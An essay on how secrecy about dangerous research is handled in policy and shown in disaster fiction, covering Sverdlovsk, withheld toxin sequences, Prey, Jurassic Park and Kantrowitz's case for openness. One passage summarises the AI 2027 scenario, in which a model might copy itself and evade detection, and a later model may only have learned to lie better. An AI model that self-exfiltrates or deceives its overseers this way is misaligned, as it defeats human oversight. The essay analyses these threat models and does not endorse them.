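# Secrecy in stories of technological disaster and in policy on dangerous research

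## What is kept secret in dangerous research, and from whom

Secrecy in research means deliberately keeping information from someone, and disclosure means giving it to a stated audience. Governments, companies and scientists use both to handle work that could do great harm, such as research on dangerous germs, nuclear weapons, code-breaking and advanced artificial intelligence. Novels and films more often present secrecy as the cause of disaster. Part of the disagreement comes from using the word "secrecy" for very different acts.

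Secrecy about dangerous research can have very different effects. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, and the authorities blamed the resulting deaths on contaminated meat. In 2013 researchers who believed they had found a new type of botulinum toxin, an extremely potent poison, announced the discovery but withheld the gene sequence because it could have helped someone produce the toxin.

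*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) describes who was told about the laboratory leak at Sverdlovsk. Senior officers learned of it, but nobody informed the city's officials or the Ministry of Defence in Moscow. The KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, and officials sent fabricated death reports to the victims' families. In June 1980, more than a year after the leak, residents heard the story blaming meat from illegal market stalls. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, while witnesses put the deaths at about 105. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident thirteen years after it happened. This secrecy did not prevent anyone from getting a weapon, since news of a laboratory leak is almost useless to a would-be poisoner, though it is valuable to doctors treating patients.

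The researchers who discovered the new botulinum toxin disclosed its existence but withheld its sequence to keep it from anyone who might want to make the poison. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recounts that they asked to publish without placing the sequence in a public database, and that the journal agreed because no antitoxin was known to work against the toxin. The omission also kept the sequence from other scientists, which reduced the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories did obtain strains of the bacterium, their results contradicted the original papers by showing that the sequence was less novel than the discoverers had thought and that an existing antitoxin worked. Withholding the sequence probably helped the mistake last longer.

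### Two questions to ask of any secret

People may hide the methods and results of research, the existence of a project, its hazards and accidents, or the reasons for a decision. They may hide these from possible misusers, rivals, scientific peers, overseers such as regulators and health authorities, or the public.

Researchers can disclose a discovery to one audience and keep parts of it secret from another. In December 2026 the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government. They told the public that the weaknesses existed and that a newer family of standards did not share them, but withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

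Sometimes the project itself is secret. In *Secrecy versus Openness*, Dyson quotes the first formal secrecy rules at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the atomic bomb. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, announced them in November 1943 so that no part of the work would "fall into private or foreign hands".

Keeping secrets from overseers differs from keeping them from the public, because overseers can act on what they learn. In the 1950s, a polio vaccine from the American company Wyeth Laboratories caused 37 cases of polio, and the report on them stayed confidential. One can imagine a case for keeping such a report out of the newspapers for a few weeks, but according to Dhawan and colleagues, even the health authorities, who were best placed to intervene, did not get it.

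The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lets overseers see more than the public. It provides for a single review body to advise federal agencies on whether to fund certain risky experiments. The body must report on its recommendations every year but leave out anything that might compromise national security, the safety of research or confidential business information, so the public may not see all the reasons for advice that agencies receive in full.

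| Information withheld | From whom | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A result | Possible misusers | Researchers leave a toxin's gene sequence out of a public database | Lewis and colleagues |
| A method | Scientific peers and possible attackers | Two AI companies announce weaknesses in cryptography but not how they found them | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| The existence of a project | Rivals | The United States hides its wartime bomb laboratory | Dyson |
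| A hazard | Overseers | A report on polio cases caused by a vaccine does not reach health authorities | Dhawan and colleagues |
| An accident | The public | Soviet officials blame an anthrax leak on bad meat | Dhawan and colleagues |
| The reasons for a decision | The public | A review body leaves sensitive grounds out of its yearly report | US government |

### The terms

An *information hazard* is a risk that arises when true information spreads and may cause harm or help someone cause it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this definition in *Information Hazards* (2011), along with about thirty types of hazard, with examples from weapon blueprints to film spoilers. The Soviet story about meat did harm, but it doesn't fit the definition because it was a lie.

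The definition also doesn't specify whose harm counts. Bostrom remarks that, from a criminal's point of view, the police learning his location is an information hazard. Soviet officers could likewise have argued, correctly, that the truth about Sverdlovsk was hazardous to them. When an institution withholds a fact as too dangerous to release, it matters a good deal who would be in danger.

*Dual-use research* has a legitimate purpose, but its results could also be used to do serious harm. The World Health Organization's *Piloting of the global guidance framework* similarly describes it as innovation designed for good that people can also misuse. In biology the category is very wide. Lewis and colleagues point out that even learning how a common medicine works might help someone who wants to defeat it, and they see no clear line between information fit only for harm and information that is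 safe for everyone.

Research can also cause harm without bad intentions. The foreword to WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) lists accidents and inadvertent misuse alongside deliberate misuse. Withholding a result is a defence against people who mean harm but offers little protection against accidents. Lewis and colleagues argue that withholding information from well-meaning researchers makes accidental misuse more likely.

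*Gain-of-function research* gives an organism new or stronger properties. Much of it raises no concern, such as engineering bacteria to make human insulin. Policy concerns the experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous, but it is hard to say which experiments those are. Earlier American rules relied on lists, and Lewis and colleagues objected that hazardous work could easily fall outside them.

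The 2026 policy replaces the lists with a two-part test. To meet it, research must first seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, including a more harmful or more transmissible agent, resistance to treatment, or the return of an extinct agent. It must also be capable of "significant negative societal consequences", which the US government says can include an information hazard. Under that wording, an experiment could meet the second part through what its results reveal, even if nothing escapes from the laboratory.

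*Prior restraint* is when officials prevent publication rather than punish it afterwards. The botulinum omission was not prior restraint, because the researchers asked for it themselves. Official advice is not prior restraint either. In a dispute that began in 2011 over two bird flu papers, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended against publication, but the board only advises the US government and could not forbid publication.

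Asking researchers to stop their work differs from asking them to keep it secret, because if the research isn't done there are no findings to conceal, at least until somebody else does it. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, the American code-breaking agency, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their work on cryptography, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

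### Two meanings of nanotechnology

The word "nanotechnology" is confusing in this subject because people use it for both a large existing industry and hypothetical machines that nobody has built. These machines would be the size of molecules and could build objects atom by atom and copy themselves. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986), together with the fear that such machines might copy themselves without limit and consume the living world, a scenario known as "grey goo".

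The nanotechnology industry makes engineered nanomaterials, which are particles, fibres and coatings that usually have at least one dimension between 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Materials can behave differently at that size, and manufacturers put them into sunscreens, textiles, paints and batteries. These materials do not copy themselves. Their possible risks resemble those of other chemicals, such as lung damage in workers who handle fine dust.

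Secrecy about a self-copying machine would mean keeping a workable design from anyone reckless enough to build it. A company that uses a nanomaterial, in sunscreen for example, might instead withhold a toxicity test or an ingredient from regulators, workers and customers. Arguments for keeping the machine's design secret do not support withholding this information about the sunscreen.

### Why scientists publish, and why they sometimes do not

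Scientists normally publish, partly for selfish reasons. Credit for a discovery generally goes to whoever publishes it first, and careers depend on credit. Lewis and colleagues observe that universities seldom grant tenure for research that scientists choose not to publish.

Publication also lets other people check a claim and reuse the work. The claims in the botulinum papers went unchecked until other laboratories had the strains. When a sequence is published, another group can use it to develop a treatment. Many funders now require grant-holders to make their data public. Governments have supported openness too. In 1985 President Ronald Reagan directed that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and Germany's constitution protects freedom of research.

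A researcher who withholds something needs a reason, usually safety, national security or commercial advantage. These reasons protect different people. Someone who withholds a result for safety wants nobody to use it for harm. A government that withholds a weapon design for national security wants to deny it to its enemies while it goes on building the weapon. It faces what Bostrom calls an enemy hazard, in which an enemy grows stronger by learning what we know. A company fears that a competitor will gain in the same way, and protects itself with non-disclosure agreements, physical security and pay schemes that discourage staff from leaving. It may also take out patents, though a patent requires the inventor to publish the invention in return for a temporary monopoly.

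Some of the people who worked under national security secrecy criticized it. The physicist Edward Teller, a colleague of Oppenheimer's, complained in 1981 that classification had continued after the war until the United States had millions of secret technical documents. Teller thought the restrictions harmed the country far more than the information could have helped others. Dyson believes that events have proved Teller right about digital computing, satellite reconnaissance and GPS, all of which the United States later opened up. Those technologies have enormous civilian uses, however, so their success is weak evidence about secrecy for bomb designs or pathogens.

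In practice, the motives for secrecy are mixed. Under the 2026 American policy, research institutions are to avoid publicly releasing information that would compromise national security, the safety and security of research, or confidential business information. Institutions that take federal money must also report any dangerous gain-of-function work they do with other funds, and officials are to treat those reports as proprietary business information where appropriate. Although the policy's purpose is safety, commercial confidentiality could therefore keep people who live near such a laboratory from learning about the work.

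The stated reason for secrecy can also conceal another motive. A scientist who withholds a sequence for safety also delays competitors. In a commentary on the botulinum affair, quoted by Lewis and colleagues, Keim called it unethical to impede rival researchers for personal, professional or commercial motives. Fear of blame is not among the official grounds for secrecy, but it would explain much of what happened at Sverdlovsk. The leak had exposed the Soviet Union to the charge of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and officials could treat that embarrassment as a matter of national security.

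### Bacon's House of secrets

The idea that researchers should choose what to publish is about four centuries old. Francis Bacon's utopian story *The New Atlantis*, published in 1627, describes an island with an advanced research institute called Salomon's House. Its fellows consult on which of their discoveries to publish, and they all "take an oath of secrecy" to conceal the rest.

In Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*, the fellows of Salomon's House hide their methods but disclose hazards. They reveal some of their secrets to the state and withhold others. Twelve of the thirty-six fellows sail abroad under the names of other nations and bring home books and experiments, while the rest of the world does not know that their island exists. Members of the House also tour the island's cities to announce useful inventions, and to forecast diseases, plagues, storms and earthquakes and advise people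 on how to prevent or remedy them. Bacon also provides for credit, with a statue and a generous reward for the inventor of anything valuable.

Bacon writes only that the fellows conceal what they "think fit to keep secret", without explaining why. The scholar Benjamin Farrington, in *The New Atlantis of Francis Bacon*, suggests, naturally enough, that they hold back whatever might harm mankind. Nobody outside the House reviews the fellows' judgement, and the state could hardly do so, since it hears only some of the secrets.

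## Why secrecy causes the disaster in so many stories

The oath of secrecy on Bacon's island does no harm, and the islanders prosper. In later fiction, hidden research tends to end in disaster. Film scholars have counted how often hidden research appears on screen, but they have not separately counted the films in which the secrecy itself causes the disaster.

### How often films hide the laboratory

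*Of power maniacs and unethical geniuses* (Weingart, Muhl and Pansegrau, 2003), the main quantitative study, covers 222 fiction films from eight decades. It found that film-makers dramatise the threat from science by showing a scientist who works in secret, beyond the control of universities and colleagues. *Chemists and their Craft in Fiction Film* (Weingart, 2006) examines how the same films treat chemistry and explains the team's methods.

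The researchers found about 400 films about science. They sampled the ones they could obtain and tried to keep each decade's share of the sample close to its share of the 400. Students in a research seminar then watched most of the films and filled in a code sheet with about 120 categories.

A fifth of the films show science as a secret activity in a private basement. Over 40% of the films that deal with chemistry show research in a private laboratory at home, which is typically secret too. Robotics has the highest share of secrecy of any field, followed by chemistry. Anthropologists and zoologists mostly work outdoors, and scholars in the humanities work at universities, where anyone can find them.

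Weingart acknowledges that the sample does not represent all films about science, and that the team checked only in very few cases whether different coders gave the same answers. For that reason he ran no further statistics, and he asks readers to compare the percentages with one another instead of taking them at face value. Four fifths of the films have no secret basement, but the count does support a link between secrecy and fear, because the fields that films show being studied in secret are the ones people find socially or ethically troubling. He adds that dangerous practices also occur in real universities and government facilities. The anthrax at Sverdlovsk, for example, came from a military laboratory.

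More recent films set the secret research inside a company. In *Frankenstein 2.0*, Meyer, Cserer and Schmidt (2013) studied 48 films about the creation of artificial life, nearly all of which had earned more than $10 million worldwide. In 35 of them, the science resembles synthetic biology, the engineering of new biological systems. The researchers grouped the scientists in those 35 films by whom they work for. Eight work for themselves, as in older stories, often on an island or outside the city. Another eight are employees who pursue their own projects, often without telling their employer. In *Splice* (2010), for example, two company scientists hide their experiment and eventually move to a remote farmhouse, and in *Deep Blue Sea* (1999) a researcher hides her genetic alteration of sharks from her own team. Ten more scientists only carry out orders.

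Newer studies of AI on screen did not measure secrecy. *Who Makes AI?*, a 2023 Cambridge report on gender by Cave, Dihal and colleagues, started with 1,413 popular or prize-winning films and found 86 that show somebody making an AI. A corporation makes it in 32 of these and a military organisation in ten. One case study is *Ex Machina* (2014), in which the head of a search-engine company builds humanlike robots at a home that visitors can reach only by helicopter. *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, by Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), used software to group passages from the synopses of 113 films by vocabulary. The largest group, 27% of the classified text, has words such as "door", "gun" and "run", and the researchers labelled it "antagonist". This shows that AI films contain a lot of fighting. The old result about robotics is still the nearest thing to a measurement of secrecy.

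### The secret in *Prey*

Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) is a good example of a story about a company secret. The physicist Freeman Dyson summarized its plot in a review for The New York Review of Books in February 2003. Julia works for Xymos, a Silicon Valley firm that builds robots smaller than a red blood cell, a hypothetical form of nanotechnology. She is struggling in secret to turn the robots into a flying camera for the US Army. She adds living bacteria so that they can reproduce and evolve, and software that lets them learn. They still fail to meet the Army's specifications, and the Army stops paying.

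Julia cannot accept her company's failure. She tries to sell the same machines as a medical scanner, tests them on herself and becomes infected. The machines gradually take control of her mind. She then infects three colleagues and releases a swarm outdoors, where it hunts animals and multiplies.

The reader learns all this late, because the narrator is her husband Jack, a programmer who lost his job after exposing his employer's misconduct. A review in The New Atlantis lists the early clues. The couple's baby develops a rash that vanishes inside a hospital scanner. Their son says that men in space suits vacuumed his room. Julia and her colleagues suddenly look very fit. Xymos hires Jack because the robots run on a program he wrote, and only then does he find out what has happened. He destroys the swarm with fire and explosives and is left wondering what else the company is developing.

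If Julia had announced her plan to let the robots reproduce, some biologist would have asked what would happen if they got out, and Crichton would have needed a reason for everyone to ignore the biologist. Because nobody outside Xymos knows enough to object, he never has to write an argument that the wrong side wins.

The same secret also explains why nobody stopped the disaster, a question any disaster story raises. In a rich country, many people have the job of preventing disasters, including regulators, insurers, funders and safety officers. A novelist who left the project in the open would have to account for all of them. Keeping it secret lets the novelist leave them out and limit the cast to a family and a few colleagues. The film laboratories in Weingart's sample are similarly small, typically with one scientist and at most one assistant.

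Secrecy also gives the hero something to discover. Dyson describes the main part of *Prey* as Jack's slow realisation that something is wrong with his wife and her project. If Xymos had listed the hazard on a public register, Jack could have read about it there instead of discovering it gradually.

Secrecy makes it easy to assign blame once the work is discovered, because people who hide their work appear to know that they shouldn't be doing it. Blame is harder to assign when a whole organisation is responsible. Meyer and colleagues noticed that films about research teams and companies often leave open who is to blame. In *Jurassic Park*, the main researchers go home for the weekend just before the catastrophe.

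Finally, secrecy gives the danger time to grow. Crichton's swarm evolves by the hour while Julia says nothing about it, and each generation is stronger and cleverer than the one before.

Secrecy could make a real accident more likely or more serious by shutting out critics and delaying the response, but the small cast and good mystery it provides only help the author. Secrecy is also not the root of the trouble in *Prey*. Dyson reads Julia as a capable, well-meaning woman who gambles because she cannot afford to lose, and the threat of bankruptcy would have tempted her to take the risk even if the work had been done in the open.

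### Other secrets, other disasters

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein hides both his creature's existence and the way he made it, but only the first secret harms anyone in the book. He builds the creature alone in a room at the top of his lodgings, runs away when it comes to life and tells nobody. When it kills his young brother, he stays silent while a court condemns an innocent servant, partly because he expects people to think him mad. He promises to tell his bride everything on the day after their wedding, but the creature kills her on the wedding night. His silence leaves the people around him unaware of the danger. He also refuses to tell Walton, the explorer who writes down his story, how he gave the creature life, because he does not want anyone to repeat the experiment.

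In *Jurassic Park*, Crichton's 1990 novel and the 1993 film, a company called InGen breeds dinosaurs on an island and hides them from competitors and the public. Because of this secrecy, outside experts learn what the park contains only when they visit, too late for their advice to be of much use. The secrecy also fails to protect InGen from its competitors. The collapse begins when a programmer shuts down the security systems to steal embryos for a rival firm.

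Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) is the clearest example of secrecy causing the disaster. The Soviet Union has built a machine that will automatically destroy life on Earth if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons. The machine is meant to deter an attack, which it can do only if other countries know about it, but the Soviet leader is waiting to announce it at a party congress the following Monday. An American general sends his bombers to attack before the announcement. The machine works as designed, but keeping it secret makes it useless as a deterrent. Telling the Americans might have prevented the disaster, although the general is so deranged that he might have attacked anyway. His own secrecy also contributes, because he alone knows the code that would recall the planes.

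The more recent *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is unusual because it says it aims to predict events accurately, not to recommend them. It describes month by month how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own AI research. In the scenario's January 2027, the company's safety team finds that a new model, Agent-2, might be able to copy itself onto other computers and avoid detection if it escaped. OpenBrain cites this danger when it decides against a public release, though it also wants the model for its own research. Knowledge of what Agent-2 can do stays within an "elite silo" of the immediate team, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen American officials, and the Chinese spies who have been inside the company for years.

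A month later China steals Agent-2's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. As at InGen, secrecy keeps out everyone except the rival. By April the company has a more capable model, Agent-3, which it also keeps secret. Its researchers cannot tell whether training has made the model honest or only better at lying. Most people in the silo believe the training has worked, and the company generally expects doubters to prove otherwise. Outside scientists might have tried to do so, but they do not know there is anything to dispute.

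Unlike in *Prey*, the government knows. OpenBrain briefs the White House's security staff, the Department of Defense and a federal AI safety institute, and the officials are most interested in how well Agent-2 can hack. Telling overseers about a danger has limited value if they mainly see an advantage.

### Why writers keep using it

One explanation is historical. Weingart, drawing partly on the literary scholar Roslynn Haynes, traces the hidden laboratory back to the alchemist. Secrecy was one of the clearest differences between alchemy and modern science. Late medieval writers used the crazed alchemist to warn against chasing wealth and immortality. In the eighteenth century, Christian Romantic writers made the same complaint about the new experimental science, accusing scientists of seeking knowledge for its own sake and forgetting God. Earlier characters of this kind had mostly ruined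 themselves, but starting with Frankenstein, the scientist's pride ruined the people around him. Film-makers adopted both the character and his basement laboratory, often including its gothic stonework.

The influence of alchemist stories explains the settings better than it explains the secrecy. The scientists in *Splice* have colleagues, an employer and a modern laboratory, yet they still hide what they are doing. If secrecy were only a holdover from the alchemist, we would expect it to have disappeared along with the old settings.

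The physicist and science fiction writer David Brin gives a more practical explanation in his 2013 essay *Our Favorite Cliché*. He argues that a thriller writer has to keep the hero in danger for 400 pages or ninety minutes. If competent police officers or officials thanked the hero and took over, as anyone would want in real life, the story would end. Writers therefore assume that institutions never work and that everyone is stupid.

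Brin complains that science fiction writers keep every innovation secret, so that nobody can find its flaws and deal with them in advance, and that they seldom invite the public to share in it. He calls "competence and openness" "the buzz kills of drama". He imagines a Crichton scientist who realizes that if he discussed his work with hundreds of peers, they would catch some of his mistakes and nobody would die. He also suggests that the owner of Jurassic Park could have bred only plant-eaters for the first ten years.

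Brin's theory predicts that the more powerful the enemy is, the less foolish society needs to be, because the enemy is dangerous enough on its own. He points to *Independence Day* (1996), where the alien invaders are so strong that the American government and army can be both competent and good. This prediction would be fairly easy to check against a large sample of films, but Brin offers only examples that he picked himself. His theory also doesn't explain why secrecy is more common in films about some sciences than others. A film about archaeology needs suspense as much as one about robots does, yet archaeologists rarely work in secret. The historical account helps here because it explains which kinds of scientist audiences already distrust. Those old fears may guide writers in choosing which scientists to show working in secret when the plot depends on help failing.

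Stories in which everyone knows about the danger mostly support Brin's argument. In *Don't Look Up* (2021), two astronomers warn politicians that a comet is about to hit the Earth, and the politicians fail to act. A guide to scientists in film, Horizons' *A little tour of archetypes in pop culture*, groups it with *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), in which a climate researcher warns in vain. It calls such characters Cassandras, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. In these films, indifference explains why nobody acted, provides culprits and uses up the time available, as secrecy does in *Prey*. It cannot supply a mystery, which may be one reason *Don't Look Up* is a satire and not a thriller. These films are imperfect counterexamples, because neither the comet nor the changing climate comes from a laboratory.

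*Apollo 13* (1995), which Brin also lists as an exception, is a better one. In the film, a spacecraft fails in full view of the world and the space agency responds with great skill. It was a hit, so writers can do without secrecy and fools, although this plot came from real events.

The mad scientist who works in secret is rarer outside commercial film. Felgueiras and Ruão, in *Science on screen*, looked at 170 short films that independent film-makers had sent to a science film festival in Portugal in 2023, and found that they avoided the mad scientist. That fits the idea that commercial films keep using the character for suspense. But the festival accepted documentaries and required every entry to have a scientific character, so one would expect few mad scientists in secret laboratories anyway.

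Secrecy may cause the disaster in so many stories partly because governments and companies do hide dangerous work. Meyer and colleagues think that film-makers followed a real trend when they moved their biologists into industry. But although a community of amateur biologists was growing at the time, none of the 48 films has anyone engineering organisms in a garage.

### Whether the stories change what people believe

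Nick Bostrom, whose definition of an information hazard appeared earlier, argues in *Existential Risks* (2002) that if films, television and novels shape audiences' sense of which futures are realistic, they will overestimate the likelihood of whatever makes a good story, because it feels familiar. He calls this "good-story bias". For example, sudden human extinction may be far more probable than a war in which heroes beat off robot warriors, but few people have seen it depicted because it would be no fun to watch. He recommends giving more credence to boring possibilities and less to dramatic ones.

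Bostrom does not discuss secrecy, but his argument easily extends to it. A disaster that begins with an approved project, a published hazard and a committee that underestimates the risk would make a dull film. People who have seen many films about hidden laboratories may expect danger from secret research and overlook it in research that was openly approved.

The bias could also affect which kind of harm people think of. *Prey* is about an accident. In the same paper, Bostrom worries less about the accidental release of self-copying machines than about their deliberate misuse, because engineers could guard against accidents, for example by making the machines depend on a chemical that does not exist in the wild. The New Atlantis's reviewer also thought intentional misuse was more likely than a runaway swarm. Withholding information guards against misuse far better than against accidents,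 so people who get their ideas from stories about accidents will mostly hear the case for openness.

Forecasts may go through a similar filter. *Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future*, an essay on an internet forum, argues that a prediction built like good fiction is more interesting to read and so spreads further. *AI 2027* is a likely example. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it engaging, and the other authors say that the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are theirs. Good prose doesn't make a forecast wrong, but it does mean that the forecast's popularity is no evidence that it is right.

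All this depends on Bostrom's supposition, which hardly anyone has tested. Weingart wrote in 2006 that we know "next to nothing" about what films do to people's opinions of science, though he mentions one scholar who considers the mad scientist an extremely effective form of criticism. But Crichton, who had a stake in the question as the author of *Jurassic Park*, told scientists not to worry, since only 8 to 15% of Americans had seen the film and films show every profession in a bad light. Meyer and colleagues called the question largely unexplored in 2013. They assumed that films have an influence because most Europeans and Americans got their information about science chiefly from television, films and the internet, but that only shows that people were exposed to these media. In 2025 Felgueiras and Ruão still described the evidence as limited, and noted that audiences interpret the same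 film differently depending on their social circumstances.

Cave and colleagues cite a survey in which 63% of women working in science and technology called Dana Scully, the scientist in the television series *The X-Files*, a role model. One of the survey's publishers was 21st Century Fox, whose studio made the series, and choosing a career is very different from judging the risks of a secret laboratory. Weingart notes, however, that opinion polls repeatedly show high public trust in science, even after most of a century of stories about mad scientists. Nobody can say how high that trust would have been without these stories.

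Some stories reach people in power. Vice President JD Vance told an interviewer in 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. That does not show that it changed his mind about anything, and some readers took the story mainly as a warning about competition with China.

### A novel in a policy debate

*Prey* entered the argument over nanotechnology within months of publication, as Crichton intended. He says in his preface that "self-deluded recklessness" will one day collide with our growing technological power. The New Atlantis's reviewer discussed the novel's swarm and then turned to the policies being proposed at the time. In January 2003 the campaign group ETC had demanded an immediate halt to the commercial production of new nanomaterials. Two months earlier the law professor Glenn Reynolds had considered a complete ban and a restriction to military use, and had rejected both in favour of modest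 regulation with a good deal of self-regulation by scientists. The reviewer found Reynolds's proposals sober but probably too weak, and predicted that the swarm would shape the public's first impression of the technology more than his paper would. However, a story about robots that reproduce is a poor guide to existing nanomaterials.

Dyson began his own review of *Prey* by criticizing its science. He calculated that a flying robot the size of a blood cell could move at most a tenth of an inch per second, and that the sunlight falling on it could not power even that. He thought these errors did not matter. Nevil Shute's *On the Beach* (1957), a novel in which fallout from a nuclear war slowly kills everyone on Earth, also got nearly all its details wrong, but Dyson thought it had still taught the world that nuclear war means death. Brin similarly claims that the book's warning helped prevent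 such a war. Neither offers evidence beyond the book's fame and the fact that the war did not happen. Dyson then said he would assume that the basic message of *Prey* (that biological knowledge had become as dangerous as nuclear technology) was true, and asked what to do about it.

Dyson's opponent was Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In a *Wired* article in April 2000, Joy had argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put mass destruction within reach of small groups, because they would need only knowledge, not large facilities or rare materials. The two men debated the subject at Davos in January 2001, where the organisers asked Dyson to take an extreme position to make the debate interesting.

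Joy proposed five steps. Scientists and business leaders should vow not to work on weapons of mass destruction. An international body should examine the dangers of new technology in public. Companies should face stricter liability, backed by insurance. Nations should jointly control knowledge that is too dangerous to sell. Researchers should relinquish the most dangerous knowledge altogether. The list combines openness with restriction, and joint control would involve secrecy, since those who held the knowledge would keep it from others.

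Dyson called the last two steps censorship. He said biologists had shown a better way in the 1970s, when they voluntarily stopped gene-splicing experiments for ten months while they worked out safety rules. The New Atlantis's reviewer did not accept that precedent, because the scientists had deliberately left weapons and wider ethical questions out of their discussions. Dyson also praised President Nixon's 1969 decision to give up America's biological weapons, and Joy cited biological weapons as a case where relinquishment was clearly wise. The two men agreed about giving up biological weapons but disagreed about whether anyone should halt an inquiry before it has done any harm.

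On that question, Dyson went back to John Milton's *Areopagitica* (1644), a plea to the English Parliament against the licensing of books. Milton admitted that books could be dangerous and that the state should watch them and "thereafter" punish the ones that caused harm, but he objected to stopping them in advance. He argued that good and evil come from the same material, so a censor who removes one also removes the other. Dyson suggested replacing "book" with "experiment". The argument then becomes a case against prior restraint of research, and the point about good and evil describes dual-use research rather well.

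Dyson anticipated the objection that nobody can recall a living organism once it is loose. He replied that Parliament's fear of books was just as reasonable, since people had been killing one another over religious doctrine for decades. This answers only part of the objection. A book does harm through its readers, who can argue with it or put it down, while a germ can harm people without their agreement. Milton's rule also works only if the authorities can see what has been published. Nobody outside Xymos could have judged Julia's experiment "thereafter", because they didn't know about it until the swarm was already hunting.

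## Does secrecy make accidents more likely?

In *Prey*, the swarm gets loose because nobody who might have objected to Julia's robots knew about them. The claim that secrecy works like this in real laboratories is easier to test in steps. Outside experts cannot find mistakes in work they have never seen. Without their scrutiny, whoever has the higher rank wins arguments inside the project, and managers can hide waste and misconduct. News of a near miss does not reach other laboratories with the same fault. If something escapes, doctors do not know what they are treating, so the victims get the right drugs late.

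Secrecy can make an accident deadlier by delaying treatment, but the delay cannot have caused the accident. Secrecy can also keep an accident out of the records, which makes it hard to tell whether secret laboratories have more accidents than open ones. People who blame secrecy for disasters often do not distinguish between these effects.

### Kantrowitz's argument

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz (1989) gave the fullest version of the argument in a short essay, *The Weapon of Openness*. He had done military research himself. According to Reason's profile of him, *Mr. Nose Cone and the Weapon of Openness*, his experiments in the 1950s solved the problem of bringing missile warheads back through the atmosphere without burning them up. His title comes from Niels Bohr, who wanted governments to be open about nuclear weapons. Kantrowitz accepted some secrets, such as the positions of submarines,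 but thought that when countries develop military technology during a long peacetime rivalry, a democracy gains more from openness than its enemies do. He expected AI, genetic engineering and Drexler's self-copying machines to have military uses as important as nuclear weapons, and thought that living with them would take much more openness.

Kantrowitz separates ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone important, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people protect for the sake of money, politics or prestige. Correcting a cherished error takes a fight. In open science the fight happens at meetings and in journals, where outsiders can take part. In a secret project it becomes a contest of political strength, even if both sides still use scientific language. The managers of a large government programme always need allies, and a technical decision may determine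 whether money goes to Ohio or to Texas. If outside scientists can criticize the decision, the managers also have to consider whether it is right.

He expects secrecy to do the most damage in ambitious projects, because a big advance depends on trying things and discarding the ones that fail, whereas engineers planning a small improvement already know most of what they need. Someone with a really new idea also usually has to persuade people outside the organisation before anyone inside will listen, and secrecy makes that much harder.

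Kantrowitz also linked secrecy to corruption. In 1982 President Reagan signed an order that forbade officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency, mistakes or embarrassment. Kantrowitz read the prohibition as a short list of what people use secrecy for, and remarked that it orders criminals not to conceal their crimes. He thought the abuse spreads when people see their colleagues profit from it and go unpunished.

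Kantrowitz thought secrecy could work well in a short emergency because this spread takes time. The United States set up new scientific organisations at the start of the Second World War, and their recruits would not tolerate colleagues who used secrecy to get ahead. He was convinced that the war would have gone quite differently if the country had entered it with an old, well-developed system of secrecy.

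He offers little evidence for any of this. He told Reason that he would like to know more about the history of secrecy so he could make a better case, and that studying it was high on his to-do list. He also warns readers that scientists, himself included, are biased towards openness because they are rewarded for publishing.

Kantrowitz's theory predicts that secret organisations get worse as they age. The National Security Agency dates from 1952, and some American defence contractors have done classified work for even longer, yet they were not obviously less capable in the 1980s than in the 1950s. This is a rough comparison, since their budgets grew and they might have done better still in the open. But it is up to Kantrowitz to show the decline he claims, and he doesn't. A government can sensibly tolerate secrecy that does about the same damage every year for as long as the secret is worth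 more than the damage, but if the damage keeps growing, every secret programme needs an end date.

Private companies are another difficulty for Kantrowitz, since most develop their products in secret and few fail as a result. He has a partial answer, because his complaint is about work that escapes both public scrutiny and the market. A company that hides a bad design from critics still has to sell the product, and customers soon find the fault. The market is a poor safeguard in dangerous research, where the first sign of a fault may be an outbreak.

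Kantrowitz's best example is code-making. Admiral Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency, had objected to open research on cryptography because it might show other countries that their codes were insecure. Kantrowitz noticed that Inman seemed to assume foreign agencies working in secret would miss things that a handful of mathematicians would find in the open. If so, the American agency might miss them too. Kantrowitz also told Reason that in both world wars the Germans went on using codes that the British had broken. But the National Security Agency seems to have known about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking codes, years before academics published it, so a secret agency can also be ahead of open research.

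Kantrowitz's essay is about how fast weapons improve, but its argument about errors can reasonably be extended to accidents. Ignoring criticism can delay a missile, and the same kind of neglect could let a germ escape from a laboratory. But Kantrowitz also favours openness because it speeds up technology, which someone who fears the technology may see as a reason for secrecy.

### Who would catch the mistake

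Openness prevents accidents only if somebody uses the information. Brin argues in *In Defense of a Transparent Society* that markets, science and democracy flourish in proportion to how much the people in them know, because informed people can hold one another to account. He gives the example of a restaurant, where diners in an open room seldom eavesdrop because the people they lean towards would notice. If the owner put paper screens between the tables, everyone would seem to have more privacy, but a snoop could listen at the screen without being caught. Brin quotes Oppenheimer, who had announced the secrecy rules at Los Alamos, as saying that "in secrecy error undetected will flourish and subvert."

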